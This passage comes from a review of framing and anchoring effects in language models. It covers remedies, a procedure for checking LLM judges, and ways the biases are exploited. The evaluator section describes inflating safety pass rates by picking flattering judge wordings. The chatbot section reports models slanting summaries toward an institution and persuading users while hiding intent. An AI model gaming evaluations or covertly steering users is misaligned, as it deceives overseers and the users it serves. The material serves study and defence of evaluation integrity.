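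3. When the model makes a new decision, they tell it to rely on its core values, add a multiple of w to its activation, and remove the part of the result that lies along those four directions.

They tested this on moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. The framing emphasised particular values, short-term or long-term consequences, or vivid details. Much of it is closer to emphasis framing, and none of it was gain-loss framing. In one scenario, for example, one version describes a social media post as unsafe for people, and another describes it as a contested idea that opens a debate.

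| Model | Decisions changed by framing, no remedy | With a general instruction about values | With VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

The instruction in the middle column went in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. For Qwen, it achieved nearly all of the improvement without access to the activations. Placing a similar instruction next to the user's question had little effect on Llama or Mistral.

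Telling the models to be objective raised the rate to between 50% and 53%, close to the 50% that random choice between two options would produce. The instruction may therefore have disrupted the models' decisions generally instead of making the models more sensitive to framing. Ordinary paraphrasing also changed 18% to 23% of Llama's decisions, depending on the type of item, so VALIGN probably helps partly by making decisions more stable under any rewording.

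VALIGN's effect on accuracy varied. On triage questions, it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 8.2 points compared with framed prompts without a remedy. On conflicts between obligations, the change ranged from a gain of 16.5 points for Qwen to a loss of 18.8 for Mistral. Hwang, Kim and colleagues suggest that the values a model reports may conflict with the standard the task uses. An AI judge could have the same problem if the remedy made it rely on its own values instead of its written rubric.

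### Withholding irrelevant details

An engineer can remove the effect of an earlier score by leaving it out of the judge's prompt. In the experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, warnings only partly reduced the effect, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased it. An author's name can also be left out when the judge can assess the text without it.

Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to detect these effects. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges compared responses labelled with a type of author or a date. They favored responses attributed to experts most, followed by those attributed to people in general, language models, and unknown sources. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two responses changed how often the judges chose the first response by 18 percentage points, but their explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

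Withholding details that could bias the judge requires no extra model calls, but those details can still reach it. A system that sends work back for revision may keep the earlier verdict in the conversation, so the engineer should start a new conversation for each grading. The text itself may also mention that it is a revision. The judge should still see details that are evidence, such as the date if it is checking whether a summary of tax law is current.

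### Why a remedy for one effect may not help with another

Removing a difference before the model sees it has worked more reliably than telling the model to ignore it. But someone has to know which difference to remove, and each remedy removes only one kind of difference.

| Remedy | What it removes or reduces | Extra calls per answer | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the probability | The choice between success and failure figures | None if ordinary software does the rewriting | Effects of anchors, names and the order of the two figures |
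| Asking both ways | A constant lean towards one answer | 1 | Errors about the particular item |
| DeFrame | Differences between opposite questions | 3 | Differences the model fails to notice or correct |
| VALIGN | Effects of emphasis on values, time or vivid detail | None, but requires access to activations | Other framing effects, which the researchers did not test |
| Withholding details | Effects of earlier scores and author labels | None | Effects of the question's wording |

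Asking the question both ways and averaging the answers does not help with anchoring. If a failing score in the prompt lowers the probability of calling an answer good by 0.2, it does so whether the question is "Is this good?" or "Is this bad?", so the average is also 0.2 too low. There is also no anchoring equivalent of restating a probability, because an irrelevant number has no complement to balance it.

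In these trials, each remedy worked better for some biases, tasks or models than for others. In CogBias, prompts meant to counter bias made models' choices depend much less on the order of the options, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgment biases. Hwang, Kim and colleagues had derived the four directions from framing by time and vividness. When they left out the step that removes those directions, time framing changed 46% of Llama's decisions, up from 13%, while value framing still changed about 12%. Reasoning training seems to help most when the model can calculate the answer. Reading more information narrowed the framing gap for some models but not for GPT-4o-mini.

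### Checking a judge before use

Because no remedy covers every effect, an engineer should test the judge on the task it will perform, with any remedies in place.

1. **Set a tolerance.** Before running anything, decide how far the wording may move the result. If a difference of 3 points in the pass rate would change which system wins, the tolerance should be smaller than 3 points.

2. **Choose the items.** Use several hundred real outputs, including borderline ones, and have people label some of them. If 10% of the verdicts are contradictory, even an evenly split set needs about 430 items to bring the margin of error on the difference in pass rates down to 3 points.

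3. **Write paired wordings.** Ask about the property and its opposite, and add a paraphrase without negation. For factual questions, *FramingQA* (2026) offers a useful pattern, in which each question names either the right answer or a wrong one and appears in plain and negated forms. "Is the capital of Australia Sydney?" and "Is the capital of Australia not Sydney?" should get "no" and "yes", and the same questions about Canberra should get "yes" and "no". A judge that always says "yes" fails one question in each pair, while a judge that accepts whichever city is named fails both questions about Sydney.

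4. **Repeat each wording.** Run every prompt at least three times in fresh conversations, at the temperature the finished system will use. Compare disagreement between wordings with disagreement between repeats of the same wording. Only the excess is due to the wording.

5. **Compare the whole interval with the tolerance.** For one run of each wording, let a and b be the numbers of "no" to both and "yes" to both among n items. The difference in pass rates is (a − b)/n, with a 95% margin of about 1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n. With the 25 and 7 contradictions assumed earlier for GPT-5 on 300 items, the difference is 6 points and the margin 3.6, so the interval runs from 2.4 to 9.6 points. A judge passes only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, and this one would fail at 3 points.

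6. **Check accuracy separately.** Compare the verdicts with the human labels, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Repeat the whole check whenever the model, the prompt or the type of item changes.

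## How the effects could be exploited

People can exploit language models' sensitivity to framing and anchoring in several ways. Sellers can write product descriptions for the models that recommend purchases, and negotiators can open with extreme offers. Evaluators can choose the question wording that produces a better pass rate, and companies that run chatbots can have them present facts favorably. Experiments, mostly in simulations, have shown gains for sellers, negotiators and chatbot operators. The gain for evaluators is inferred from how judges respond to wording.

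### Sellers

*Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested marketing language on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and three sizes of Llama. Each model saw ten fictitious products of one kind and a general request for suggestions. The researchers rewrote one product's description to include a marketing cue but kept its price and rating the same. They shuffled the list and repeated each test 100 times. The table shows how much more or less often the models recommended the altered coffee machine or camera.

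| Cue | Typical content | Change in recommendation rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Thousands of people bought it last month | +10 to +22 |
| Discount | A special deal or percentage off | +10 to +37 |
| Authority | Experts recommend it | −20 to +20 |
| Scarcity | Only a few left | −14 to −23 |
| Exclusivity | A limited edition for select customers | −16 to −46 |

Each range covers averages across models and the two product types. Those averages include only products with a statistically significant change, often fewer than half of the ten, so a typical product gained or lost less. Scarcity and exclusivity are common in advertising to people, so a seller who copied human marketing could lose recommendations.

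The most troubling result for buyers is that advertising a discount (about 26% on average) without lowering the listed price raised the recommendation rate of more products than halving the price did. This held for all six models. Telling the models to focus on product features did not reliably protect them, and neither did Claude 3.7's reasoning mode.

Most of these cues are emphasis framing, because they add a claim. Treating popularity as a sign of quality is sensible if the claim is true, but the model can't check whether it is. The gains also depended on vague requests. In preliminary tests, when the user set a limit such as a maximum price, the models mostly sorted by that limit. The cues affected fewer products in tests with real Amazon listings, which are longer and already full of sales language. Social proof still raised Claude 3.5's recommendation rate for three laptops, from 12%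 to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) includes a test of two equivalent frames. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova, to choose between two matched products. One description ended with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". They then raised the price of the first product until the model chose it only half the time, and called this premium the price-equivalent of the wording. If the price-equivalent is 20%, the model still recommends a $100 pair of headphones half the time when the pair is priced at $120.

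This method separates cues that look equally strong when prices are the same. Six cues each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The gain-loss wording had one of the largest price-equivalents, although it won fewer choices at equal prices than a scarcity claim did. That figure probably overstates what a seller could gain by rewording one listing, because a seller can't make a competitor advertise its returns. Scarcity may work mainly as a tie-breaker between identical products, which would help explain why it did not help in Filandrianos and colleagues' more varied lists.

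Sellers can also use one model to tailor product descriptions to another. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight products. A separate model was given the sales figures and rewrote one product's description, under instructions not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, while the most successful added 23.6 points.

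The shop's owner had more influence than the sellers. Allouah and colleagues estimated a coefficient β for each badge on a listing, which changes a product's share p to

new share = p × e^β / (p × e^β + 1 − p)

An "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's share of Claude's choices from 10% to 24% (β = 1.06), and its share of Gemini's from 10% to 43%. A "Sponsored" badge slightly lowered a product's share for all three models. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it.

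Reasoning may not protect a shopping agent against every cue. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models that used a shopping website and found that preselecting a product and adding a social cue each shifted their choices. More reasoning strengthened one effect and weakened the other.

### Negotiators

When two models bargain, the seller can try to anchor the buyer with a high opening price. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 161 items from online classified ads. The seller and the buyer were copies of the same model, each with a private target price. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to start above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer about this. They ran 322 negotiations per condition.

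They scored the seller's result at a final price p as

seller's utility = (p − seller's minimum) / (seller's target − seller's minimum)

For scoring, they set the seller's minimum 30% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. One unit of utility therefore equals 70% of the gap between the two targets, so the results can be converted into prices.

| Model on both sides | Seller's utility, ordinary | Seller's utility, high opening | Rise in price, as share of the gap | Rise when the buyer is warned |
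|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.78 | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.55 | 0.96 | 29% | 15% |

In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer $1,530. With ordinary instructions, the GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. When told to start high, it opened $200 higher, at $2,750, and settled $300 higher, at $2,450. In 32 of the 50 pairs of negotiations that the researchers read, the GPT-4o buyer reported higher satisfaction after the high opening, even though it had paid more. A buyer model's reported satisfaction is therefore not a reliable safeguard against this tactic.

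The experiment shows that telling a seller to start high helps the seller, but anchoring may not be the only reason. The instruction may also make the seller concede more slowly, and a buyer that doesn't know the seller's target can reasonably take a high offer as a sign that the seller values the item. To isolate the anchor's effect, a researcher could script the seller so that only its first offer changes.

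Reasoning helped some buyers when the seller opened with a high price. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 of a unit of utility, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5 itself. OpenAI's o1 lost 0.40, about the same as GPT-4o. When the researchers warned the buyers, o1's loss fell to 0.20 and QwQ's to zero. A company whose buyer is a model could include such a warning at no cost, or have the model make the first offer. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. All of these negotiations were between models, so they don't show how much a human seller could gain from a company's purchasing agent.

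### Evaluators

A developer that wants a high safety score, or a consultant it pays, can try several wordings of the judge's question and report the one with the best result. The evaluator already has to write the prompt, and comparing wordings only requires sending questions to the judge. It doesn't require access to the judge's weights or training data, or any change to the system being tested.

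The possible gain depends on the judge and the task. GPT-5's contradictions in jailbreak detection could move a pass rate by several points. Buecheler and colleagues report a larger difference from *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024), in which GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of fictional university applicants when the prompt was about admitting them and 78% when it was about rejecting them. A judge that leans towards "no" would produce this pattern, because saying "no" to a rejection lets the applicant in. GPT-4 is an old model, and neither result involves an evaluator who chose a wording to mislead.

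Trying more wordings increases the gain even if no single one has much effect. Suppose the pass rates from different wordings vary around their average with a standard deviation of s. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of k wordings will on average beat that average by

about 0.56 × s for k = 2, 1.16 × s for k = 5, and 1.54 × s for k = 10

If scores vary across prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points around a true average of 85%, an evaluator who tries ten wordings and reports the best can expect to publish about 89.6%. An honest team could introduce the same bias by revising its prompt until the results look right. An evaluator could also influence the verdicts by showing the judge author names or earlier scores.

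The evaluator has invented nothing, so someone who repeats the published prompt on the same outputs will get nearly the same pass rate and will not uncover the choice of wording. The evidence of that choice is in the wordings that the evaluator left out.

If an evaluator publishes the exact prompt, outsiders can ask the opposite question and see whether the pass rate changes. If the evaluator publishes the verdicts from both questions, item by item, readers can count the contradictions and see which way they go without running the test themselves. The opposite question is a good second wording because it follows almost automatically from the first, leaving the evaluator little room to pick a flattering pair. To rule out a search through many pairs, the evaluator would also have to register the wording before seeing any results. An evaluator who can't release dangerous outputs can still release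 numbered verdicts. Buecheler and colleagues released their prompts, code, random seeds and records of individual trials, which shows that this degree of openness is practical.

### Chatbots and the companies that run them

A chatbot can change the tone of the facts it passes on without anyone intending it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise product reviews and news interviews, then used another model to classify each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The two classifications differed in 26.42% of cases. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and five open models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the figure is weak evidence about today's leading systems.

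To measure the effect on readers, Alessa and colleagues also asked 70 people to read either original reviews or summaries for products such as headsets and radios. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The researchers describe this as a 32% higher likelihood of buying, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

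That result is closer to a worst case than an average, because the researchers chose examples with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries of Amazon reviews changed the tone from negative to positive, depending on the model. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make readers less likely to buy.

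In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested how a goal given by an organisation affects a model's summaries. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, with three facts in favour and three against. Each model summarised the facts once as a neutral assistant and once as an employee of an institution that wanted, for example, more customers. The prompt did not tell the model to mislead anyone. The 12 model configurations included GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4, and Llama and Qwen models, some with reasoning switched on.

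Even with a goal, the models included 98.9% of the favorable facts and 98.5% of the unfavorable ones, but the goal changed the order and wording. It raised the share of pairs in which the favorable fact came before the unfavorable one by an average of 11 percentage points. Three facts on each side make nine such pairs, so about one pair per summary changed order. The wording became more favorable to the institution in all 12 configurations, as when a model describes a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". The average shift was 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to one in five mentions of a fact going from neutral to favorable.

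Legal scenarios showed almost no distortion, while those about the media, workplaces and finance showed the most. Reasoning nearly doubled the average distortion in DeepSeek V4 but slightly reduced it in Qwen3 32B. A small Qwen model judged the wording, and human checks broadly supported its judgments. However, the scores describe the summaries and don't show how many readers would decide differently.

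In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
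| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | not given |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | not given |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% |

Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label to open persuasion lowered the share only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a company can steer its users through a chatbot, but not how much of the effect came from framing, because the models could use any persuasive technique. In all of these experiments, the model either got its goal from the prompt or had none. The results are therefore not evidence that a model might frame facts to serve a goal of its own, though that is plausible.

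### Framing compared with false claims

A seller willing to lie gains more from inventing evidence than from most persuasive wording. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models a choice between a well-known skincare brand and fictional brands with the same price, rating and ingredients. With nothing added to the descriptions, a fictional brand won about 4% of head-to-head comparisons. The table shows how often a fictional brand won with different kinds of added text.

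| Model | Authority, such as an invented clinical trial | Social proof, such as user testimonials | Anchoring | Scarcity | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 69% | 34% | 32% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 81% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| All three models | 73.3% | 50.7% | 12.9% | 11.6% | 9.6% |

The authority claims had as much effect as a 15% price cut. They worked far better here than in Filandrianos and colleagues' test, probably because an invented trial with a sample size and a p-value looks more like evidence than a remark that experts recommend something. But exaggeration can backfire. The fictional brand's success rate against Claude fell to 9% with the most aggressive claims.

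False credentials also mislead models outside shopping. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding prestigious affiliations to academic papers reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in recommending them by up to 32.5%. Researchers have also studied whether similar cues can weaken models' safety filters.

Wording seems to matter most when little else distinguishes the options. This would reconcile the large price-equivalent that Buecheler and colleagues found for gain-loss wording with Chu and Hou's low figures for anchoring and loss aversion. Buecheler and colleagues used two products that were otherwise evenly matched, whereas Chu and Hou's fictional brands competed with a famous brand that the model strongly preferred.

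Invented evidence helps sellers much less when they all use it. In lists of ten brands, the famous one received 100% of recommendations when no competitor made authority claims, 19.8% when one did, and 93.8% when all nine did. A competitor that made no such claims while others did received no recommendations in 1,414 trials, so each competitor has a reason to make them, even though together they gain almost nothing.

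Framing is harder to police than lying because the statements are true. A shopping platform can demand proof of a claimed clinical trial and remove the listing if the seller has none, but a seller who advertises that customers keep nine products out of ten can prove it if it's true. To stop sellers from exploiting the wording, the platform itself would have to print the return rate in the same form for every product.
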